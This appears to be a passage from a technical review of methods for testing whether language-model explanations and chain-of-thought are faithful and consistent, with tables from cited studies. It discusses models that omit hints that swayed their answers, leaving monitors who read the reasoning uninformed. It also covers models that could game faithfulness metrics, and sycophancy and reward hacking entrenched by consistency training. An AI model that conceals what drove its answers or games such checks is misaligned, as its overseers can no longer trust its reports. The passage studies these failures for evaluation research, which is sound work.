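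Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the two smaller Llama models. With the other hints, it hardly rose as k increased. They take the rise as evidence that reasoning often omits the hint only because the reasoning is incomplete.

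The rise in faithful@k is weak evidence that a length limit caused the omissions, because faithful@k can never fall as k grows. If each response independently had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, faithful@16 would be 1 − 0.866¹⁶ = 0.90. The nearly flat curves for the other hints would appear if the chance per response were close to zero. Drawing more responses also doesn't make any of them longer, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a length limit. A user who reads one response would still usually see no mention of the hint.

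Their stronger evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint and c_h the reasoning written with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose p is 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises p to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Using the original question with the reasoning the hint produced raises p to 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.50. Most of the hint's influence here passes through the reasoning.

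For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The written arguments therefore helped move the models towards the hinted answer. In a further test with metadata hints, Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect, so its reasoning moved it away from the hinted answer.

However, reasoning can influence an answer and still mislead the reader. If a professor's opinion causes a model to write a chemical argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B, the text accurately shows how the model reached its answer from the argument but omits the professor's influence on the argument. A reader could use the text to check the argument, but not to learn whether authority sways the model.

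Zaman and Srivastava used an unreliable LLM judge to label whether reasoning traces mentioned a hint. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 80% of traces, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the traces mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched the annotators on 84% of traces. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two faithfulness tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

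Hint tests can still show whether a model discloses a known influence. Zaman and Srivastava accept this use, and disclosure may be what matters to someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. If a model almost never mentions metadata hints that change its answers, someone monitoring the model shouldn't expect its reasoning to reveal similar influences. The result doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is false.

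### Two metrics that disagree on half the explanations

Changing the test can matter even more than changing the classifier. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two metrics on explanations by GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B.

The first metric averages three scores:

- **Answerable questions.** The model writes questions based on the explanation. The score is the share that it says the explanation can answer.
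- **Counterfactual stability.** The model rewrites the explanation to support another answer. The score is 1 if reading the new version changes its answer and 0 otherwise.
- **Contextual faithfulness.** The model names the five most important words. If it still chooses an answer when all five are missing, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the share of single-word removals after which it reports having too little information.

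If all the questions are answerable, the rewrite changes the answer, and two of five single-word removals leave too little information, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8. Dhaini and colleagues set the cut-off for "faithful" at each dataset's 75th percentile, so the label means that an explanation scores high relative to others in the same dataset.

In the second metric, the model edits its explanation as little as needed to support a particular different answer, then answers again given the edited version. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that answer.

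The second metric closely resembles one component of the first, yet the two gave different labels to an average of 48.3% of explanations on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. Disagreement ranged from 36% to 54% across the four models. The average across six datasets was 50.4%. Two unrelated tests that each labelled half the explanations faithful would also disagree on 50%, so these metrics may share very little information about individual explanations.

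Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off, which was supposed to label only the top quarter of explanations faithful. On GSM8K, an average of 119 of 250 explanations were faithful by the first metric but not by the second, so the first metric labelled at least 48% faithful. This is probably because the first metric has few possible values and every explanation that ties at the cut-off counts as faithful.

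Dhaini and colleagues also used each metric to choose six explanations as prompt examples. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 43% with the first metric's examples and 8% with the second's. A developer who filters explanations for "faithfulness" could therefore get very different results depending on the metric.

### Agreement among outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests like these measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. Zaman and Srivastava summarise this criticism in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by saying that such tests don't adequately account for the model's inner workings.

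Dhaini and colleagues' second metric tests whether a model follows an edited explanation when it answers again. A model that follows any clear argument would pass, even if someone else wrote the explanation, so passing wouldn't show how the model reached its original answer.

CC-SHAP goes further by checking whether the same inputs influenced both the model's answer and its explanation. But it doesn't examine the model's internal processes, so it would give a high score even if different processes produced the answer and the explanation, as long as both responded to the same words.

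The objection limits what a passing result can show, but a failure can be more informative. If a hint changes the model's answer and the model explicitly writes that it did not use the hint, its explanation is wrong about a cause that the tester has confirmed. The tester can conclude this without knowing what happened inside the model.

### Checking the metrics with edited knowledge

Comparing metrics with one another can't show which is right. That requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava create them by editing a model's knowledge. For example, they make one copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful for the first copy and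 unfaithful for the second.

They then count how often a metric gives the faithful explanation a higher score, which they call causal diagnosticity:

D = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

A metric that assigns continuous scores at random gets 0.5. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three tasks:

| Metric | Fact checking: Qwen | Fact checking: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-step: Qwen | Multi-step: Gemma |
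|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
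| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No metric was reliable across tasks and models. The filler-tokens metric had the highest score for Qwen on fact checking, but with Gemma it usually rated the unfaithful explanation as more faithful. The paraphrasing metric varied least, but it was wrong or tied in about four of ten pairs. On the multi-step questions, no metric was significantly better than chance.

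The values near zero for simulatability and counterfactual edits are misleading, because ties count as failures. Suppose a yes-or-no metric gives both explanations the same label in 95 of 100 pairs and rates the faithful one higher in the other five. It would score 0.05 without ever rating the wrong explanation higher. When Zaman and Srivastava converted the filler tokens metric to yes-or-no, its score for Qwen on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Continuous scores can separate more pairs, but 0.5 isn't a fair baseline for a metric that often produces ties.

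The method also depends on the edits working. In most of the tests, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by stating the new fact in the prompt, and wrote the matching explanations themselves. They checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. This almost always held for fact checking, but on a fourth task, about analogies, it held for fewer than half the pairs. CC-SHAP scored 0.939 for Gemma's reasoning on that task and 0.318 for Qwen's, but neither figure means much because the explanations treated as faithful may not have been.

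### Comparing metrics with human labels

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used human labels instead. Their data came from FaithCoT-Bench, which contains reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Annotators had labelled 1,303 traces:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Incorrect answer | 281 | 233 |

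Angdembay and colleagues checked the data and found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the labels for correct and incorrect answers. Relying on the documentation would have reversed the comparison below.

Unfaithful reasoning was much more common with incorrect answers, at 45% compared with 14%. Flagging every incorrect answer would therefore catch 69% of the unfaithful traces and only 29% of the faithful ones, giving an AUROC of (1 + 0.69 − 0.29) / 2 = 0.70. A metric can reach a similar score by detecting errors, without measuring faithfulness at all. To rule this out, Angdembay and colleagues also tested the metrics on correct and incorrect answers separately:

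| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is incorrect | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

On correct answers, three automatic metrics had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.67, but two were below 0.5 until the researchers reversed the scores. The third counted reasoning steps that an entailment model classified as unsupported, and its success came largely from the length of the reasoning. On incorrect answers, no automatic metric was detectably better than chance. The LLM judge also did worse on incorrect answers, but it could still partly separate faithful from unfaithful traces.

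Step removal takes out one reasoning step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A larger change is supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning. But faithful reasoning with a correct answer had the lowest average change, 0.230, compared with 0.405 for unfaithful reasoning with a correct answer. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the missing step, while a rationalisation may depend on every step. Leave-one-out fails in a similar way when two documents contain the same answer.

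Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human grading applies here, since the annotators may have judged how plausible the text seemed. An LLM judge reads the same text, so it could agree with the annotators by responding to the same surface features. But Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal for step removal on hint-dependent traces, where an experimental intervention supplied the labels, so the annotators are less likely to have caused it.

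### Training towards one metric

A developer could reward a model for high faithfulness scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a study of how two kinds of faithfulness, contextual and parametric, interact when a model is optimised this way. Contextual tests change the reasoning text, for example by replacing it with dots, and parametric tests change the model's weights, for example to make it forget a reasoning step.

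Training a model to do better on one metric does not necessarily improve its score on another, because the metrics measure different behaviour. If a developer rewards mentions of a hint, the model could learn to add "the professor suggested B" to every response. Its score in a pattern-matching hint test would rise to 100%, but replacing its reasoning with dots might affect its answers no more than before. If the developer instead rewards answers that depend on the reasoning, the model could learn to follow its written steps more closely and still never mention the professor.

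Verbalization fine-tuning trains models to disclose artificial hints. Zaman and Srivastava note that its test cases closely resembled its training cases, so success on them doesn't establish that a model would disclose an unfamiliar influence in ordinary use.

### Comparing a decision with the model's report of it

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for evidence of faithfulness inside the model. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences. A character choosing a washing machine, for example, might care a lot about noise and little about price. The training examples showed only the choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight the character gave to each of five attributes.

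Faithfulness here is the correlation between the weights the model reported and the weights inferred from its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the faithfulness of its reports was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report.

Atkinson and colleagues do not think this correlation is enough, because a report could be accurate by coincidence. They also want the report to be grounded, meaning it comes from the process that produced the decisions. To test this, they froze the model at each of the two stages and trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on new characters. This gave them 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful model that made similar choices.

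They then used integrated gradients to score how much each part of an adapter contributed to the decisions and, separately, to the reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. Contributions to both decisions and reports peaked at layer 38 in faithful models, while contributions to decisions peaked at layer 49 in unfaithful ones.

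The calculation resembles CC-SHAP, but it compares parts of the network instead of parts of the prompt, so it comes closer to answering Parcalabescu and Frank's objection. The tester also doesn't need to know whether the report is true.

However, every faithful model started from the 3,000-step version and every unfaithful model from the 1,000-step version, so the difference in similarity could come from the longer training rather than from faithfulness. Creating faithful and unfaithful models from the same starting point would separate the two effects. The method also needs access to the model's weights. Atkinson and colleagues tested reports of five numerical preferences, which are much simpler than a written explanation of an ordinary answer.

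## When consistency and attribution scores point in different directions

Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question with probability 1. Its agreement rate is 1, its mismatch rate and semantic entropy are 0, and its XParaCon is infinite. These are the best possible values, but the model would be right only half the time on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

This model's output doesn't depend on the prompt, so gradients, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are all 0. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are also 0, whichever tokens the tester picks. A score of 0 is poor for comprehensiveness but ideal for sufficiency. Attention weights would still highlight some words, because they add up to 1 in every model.

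Testers often divide each attribution score by the total effect of the input, f(x) − f(x′), to get shares. For the constant model, this means dividing 0 by 0. For a model that almost always answers "yes", the division is possible but the shares are meaningless. If two sentences contribute 0.0002 and −0.0001 to the log-probability of "yes", their shares are 200% and −100%. If they contribute 0.0001 and 0.0003 after a rewording, the shares become 25% and 75%. The explanation seems to have changed completely, although neither sentence mattered in either wording. Normalised AOPC, Soft-NS and Soft-NC can fail in the same way because they also divide by a measure of how much the input can change the output.

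Reporting the total effect next to the shares reveals the problem. A total near zero doesn't prove that the model gives the same answer to every question, because removing a document also has little effect when the model already learned the fact in training. Including some questions whose correct answer is "no" would distinguish the two cases.

### Max-sensitivity

An explanation can also be unstable when the input does matter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution scores under a small change of input:

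max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here Φ(f, x) is the list of scores for input x, and r limits how far the altered input y can be from x. Testers estimate the maximum by trying random nearby inputs, so their estimate can be too low but not too high.

For example, let f be the larger of two numbers, and use the gradient as the explanation. At (1.01, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), because only the first number affects the output. At (1, 1.01) it is (0, 1). The inputs are 0.014 apart and the output is 1.01 for both, but the explanations are 1.41 apart.

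Both explanations are correct, so high sensitivity doesn't prove that an attribution method is faulty. *ExSum* (2022) gives the similar example of a decision tree that first checks whether a feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that a test of an attribution method should not depend on how robust the model itself is.

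Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a method is good either. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that gives the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, just as the constant model has perfect consistency. They therefore pair the measure with infidelity, which tests whether the scores predict changes in the output. In most of their tests, averaging an explanation over nearby inputs improved both measures, as long as the averaging wasn't too wide.

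Words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts, so tests on text use small edits. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) searches for the edit that changes the attributions most while leaving the predicted label the same. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) also takes into account how noticeable the edit is. Both look for the worst case, so their results don't show how much an ordinary rewording would change an explanation.

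### Matching the words of two prompts

To compare explanations of two wordings, a tester has to decide which words correspond. Suppose "The plot was superb" has scores of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.8, and "The story was really good" has scores of 0, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The measured change depends on the matching rule:

| Matching rule | Average change per original word |
|---|---|
| Match identical words, and count the full score of a missing word as change | 0.225 |
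| Match identical words, and ignore the rest | 0 |
| Match words by meaning, and add the scores of "really" and "good" | 0 |
| Match words by meaning, and average the scores of "really" and "good" | 0.10 |

*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) uses the first rule. The paper's edits include replacing words with synonyms, so an explanation that gives the synonym exactly the same score still counts as unstable. The second rule has the opposite fault, because it would give 0 even if all the importance had moved from the adjective to "story".

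Average change also depends on the size of the scores, so dividing every score by ten makes an explanation look ten times as stable. Mersha and colleagues found that attention was the most robust of five methods on BERT-type classifiers. Part of that advantage may come from the small size of attention weights, which add up to 1 and so are mostly tiny over a long review.

### Explanations of reworded prompts

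*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) compares SHAP explanations for original and paraphrased film reviews. For BERT on test sentences, the average stability score was 0.110 for the originals and 0.095 for the paraphrases, and explanations could change even when the predicted label stayed the same. Each score is an average over one set of texts, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the explanation of any one review changed.

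*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a larger effect for a method that identifies the conversation turns, and the passages within them, that led a model to give an unsafe answer. Rewording the user's turns lowered the F1 score for turns from 61.9 to 46.9 (95% confidence interval for the drop: 8.9 to 21.5 points), while F1 for passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. Each reworded turn kept its place in the conversation, so errors in matching words can't explain the larger drop. But the test kept the original labels, so a rewording that made a turn less harmful would count against the method.

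Results were more favourable in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), where the ranking of prompt parts stayed similar on average under paraphrasing. But the attention and perturbation methods, which were highly stable, split credit between duplicated instructions. The paper's own method, RISE, split credit less, but its ranking was somewhat less stable. A tester who chooses the most stable method therefore also chooses how to treat duplicates.

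LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so their scores can change between runs on the same prompt. All these comparisons therefore need a same-prompt baseline, as consistency tests do. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated each explanation ten times on the same input. Some models needed up to twelve times as many samples as others before the scores settled, and the default number of samples in a popular software library was too low for many models.

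### Similar models with different explanations

Explanations can also change when the prompt stays the same but the model changes. Müller and colleagues trained 20 recurrent networks to sort news articles by topic, using the same architecture and the same data in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. The networks averaged 91% accuracy and gave nearly identical output probabilities.

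Two networks' explanations could differ widely even when they put an article in the same category. If "goal" and "match" both indicate a sports article, one network might rely on "goal" and the other on "match", and a faithful explanation would show this difference. Across four datasets, the amount of disagreement also usually depended on whether it was measured by comparing the top-ranked features or by the distance between all the scores.

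*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It also concludes, from four attribution methods, that models with similar performance may rely on different features. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Brunet and colleagues in which the same feature scored positive in one model and negative in another with nearly the same accuracy.

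Some tests exaggerate the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* made ten versions of DistilBERT by adding random noise to its attention weights. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. The figure was 14.5% when the versions came from fine-tuning, so random noise is a poor substitute for retraining.

Two explanations are comparable only if they explain the same quantity. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) keeps the model, prompt and answer token fixed and changes only whether the attributions explain the token's logit, log-probability or probability. The rank correlations between the resulting explanations ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, and the lowest was between probability and log-probability. Plain gradients would rank the prompt tokens identically for these two quantities, because at any one input the gradient of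 the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by a positive number. A method that averages gradients along a path could rank them differently, because the multiplier changes along the path.

### The same explanation for different answers

A model's answer can also change while the explanation stays almost the same, which is common when the model is almost undecided. Suppose the log-odds of "positive" are the sum of three word scores: 2.05 for "moving", −1.50 for "slow" and −0.50 for "long". The total is 0.05, so greedy decoding gives "positive". If a rewording lowers the score for "moving" to 1.98 and leaves the others unchanged, the total becomes −0.02 and the answer becomes "negative".

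Sampling can have the same effect without any rewording. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, ten sampled one-word answers will almost always include both. The attribution scores for the log-odds of "yes" are the same in every run, because the model computes the probabilities before the software draws a token. In both examples, the explanation is stable because the model's computation is stable, and the answer changes because the two options have similar probabilities.

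### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Someone who can't inspect a closed model might explain an open one instead, on the assumption that models with similar answers have similar reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this assumption on eleven models:

- **Llama:** 3.1-8B, 3.1-70B, 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick
- **Qwen2.5:** 0.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B
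- **Closed models:** GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The researchers used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. For each prompt, they recorded the log-odds of the two answers, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. They compared models using r², the square of Pearson's correlation, which is the share of variation in one model's values that a straight line can predict from another's.

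For Llama-3.1-8B and the four Qwen models they also measured attention and hidden states. If removing a sentence moves the final hidden state by Δz, and v is the direction that separates "yes" from "no", then:

change in log-odds = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

Suppose ‖v‖ is 1 and removing a sentence moves the hidden states of two models by a distance of 10. If the cosine is 0.1 in one model and −0.05 in the other, the sentence's attributions are 1.0 and −0.5. The sentence supports "yes" in the first model and "no" in the second, even though removing it moves their hidden states equally far.

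The median r² values over pairs of models were:

| What the models share | Pairs | Removing sentences | Removing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | All models | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | All models | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention | Open models | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Size of the hidden-state change | Open models | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Direction of the change relative to v | Open models | 0.201 | 0.019 |

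Between open and closed models, the median r² for sentence attributions was 0.404, with a range from 0.031 to 0.555. One model's average attention typically explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. In another case of similar explanations accompanying different answers, Qwen2.5-0.5B attended to much the same tokens as the larger Qwen models but agreed poorly with every other model on the answers.

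The gap between answers and attributions is less clear than it appears in the table. Most models separate questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no", and this alone raises r² for the log-odds. When Chlenski and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, r² for "yes" questions was 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for attributions, and r² for "no" questions was 0.407 for log-odds and 0.429 for attributions. On questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than log-odds (0.559 compared with 0.214 for "yes"). Selecting only these questions reduces the variation in the log-odds, which also lowers their r².

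Attributions transferred partly from one model to another. The median sentence-level r² was 0.451, well above the 0.175 for shuffled attributions and well below the 0.913 or higher for repeated measurements.

Transfer from Qwen2.5-14B to GPT-4o worked best when one sentence clearly supported the answer. In the third of prompts with the strongest support, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, Qwen identified it 47% of the time. Choosing the prompts where Qwen was most confident did not raise the rate.

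These results cover multiple-choice tasks with short answers. Chlenski and colleagues excluded Claude and the GPT-5 family because their interfaces don't provide log-probabilities, so nobody can use this test to check an open model used in their place.

### Training models to agree with themselves

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models for consistency directly. They define a function φ that compares a model's responses y₁ and y₂ to two related prompts x₁ and x₂. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One way to use it is to maximise:

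L(θ) + λ × average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is an ordinary training objective, such as the log-probability of correct answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

The consistency term alone doesn't favour correct answers. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p for each wording, the average of φ is −2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0 and p = 1. Training on this term alone would push the model towards whichever answer it already gives more often to each question. If p were 0.6 for half the questions and 0.4 for the rest, the trained model would always be right on the first half and always wrong on the second. Agreement would rise from 52% to 100%, but accuracy would stay at 50%.

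Semantic entropy, XParaCon and the share of conflicting sets would all improve too. The share of questions that the model answers correctly in all five wordings would rise from 4% to 50%, even though that measure requires correct answers. Users could also no longer treat inconsistent answers as a warning sign, because the remaining errors would all be consistent.

Pres and colleagues extend the idea to stated reasons. The trainer changes a factor described as decisive in the explanation and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. This rewards agreement between explanation and behaviour, which critics say is what explanation tests measure instead of faithfulness. Because the trainer changes only the factors named in the explanation, the score could also reach its maximum while an unnamed factor still influenced the decision.

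A developer can improve this score by changing the explanations to match the decisions, or the decisions to match the explanations. Pres and colleagues include both approaches. Changing the decisions could produce a model whose explanations are accurate, but they would not accurately describe the decisions it made before training.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency metric with unhelpful answers, such as ones so cautious that they never contradict each other. They propose combining consistency training with objectives that reward helpful and specific responses, or applying it afterwards and limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier version. They also accept that consistent explanations don't guarantee honesty, but expect deception to be harder to sustain when the consistency checks cover many kinds of prompt.

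The first remedy would rule out a model that always says "yes", provided that the other objective penalises wrong answers. It is weaker on questions without an answer key, where training without labels is most attractive. Limiting drift preserves the earlier model's errors along with its abilities. In Choi's experiment, consistency training raised XParaCon and lowered accuracy on mathematics, which suggests that the trade-off is real.

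In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on 108 open models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. One group had learned sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. In the training examples for this group, users gave only correct answers and the model confirmed them, so these models learned something close to always saying "yes". Depending on the method, consistency training reduced sycophancy in 12% to 42% of runs, and more often increased it.

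Training a model on its own revised drafts reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But much of this improvement also occurred when Africa and Mani trained models on their own outputs without selecting for agreement, so greater consistency may not have caused it.

### Interpreting the combinations

The table assumes that the tester has measured variation across repeated runs of the same prompt, matched the words between the two wordings, and checked that the input has a measurable total effect.

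| Answers across rewordings | Attributions across rewordings | What this suggests | What this does not imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Stable | The model probably responds to the wordings in a similar way | That the answer is correct or the explanation faithful, since the model may repeat an error and some methods give similar scores to any input |
| Consistent | Unstable | Different parts of the prompt may lead to the same answer | That the attribution method is wrong, since the model may really rely on different words |
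| Inconsistent | Stable | The same parts may matter each time, with the decision close to a tie | That the explanation accounts for the change in the answer |
| Inconsistent | Unstable | The rewording probably changed how the model processed the question | That the model is at fault, since the rewording may have changed the meaning |
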